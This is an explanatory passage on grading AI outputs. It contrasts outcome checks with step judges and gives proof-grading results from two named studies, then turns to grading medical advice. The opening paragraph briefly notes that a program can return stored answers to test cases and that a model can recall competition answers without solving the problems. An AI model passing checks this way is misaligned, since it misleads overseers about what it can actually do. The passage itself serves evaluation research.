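Outcome checks are less reliable when a wrong method can pass them. A program can return stored answers to the test cases and fail on everything else, and a model can recall the answer to a competition problem instead of solving it. More varied tests would expose the program without anyone reading its explanation, so it is sometimes better to improve a weak outcome check than to add a step judge.

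Proofs need a different approach, because they have no outcome apart from the reasoning. Examiners can still give one verdict on the whole proof. Human judges did this for the model-written proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), labelling them correct or incorrect and marking fewer than 3 per cent as uncertain. A single verdict prevents an invalid proof from earning points for its milestones, but it doesn't show which of two failed proofs came closer to being correct. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, judges chose the best of 16 attempts at each problem. The proofs chosen by a basic pass-or-fail judge averaged 2.48 points out of 7. A judge that used the full scale, a marking scheme and repeated grading chose proofs averaging 4.14, close to the 4.62 that human experts achieved.

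A grader scoring a reply to a patient can't yet observe the outcome that matters, which is what happens after she follows the advice. The grader can compare the reply's conclusion with what a physician would recommend, but if physicians disagree about the case, the grader has to examine the reply's reasoning.
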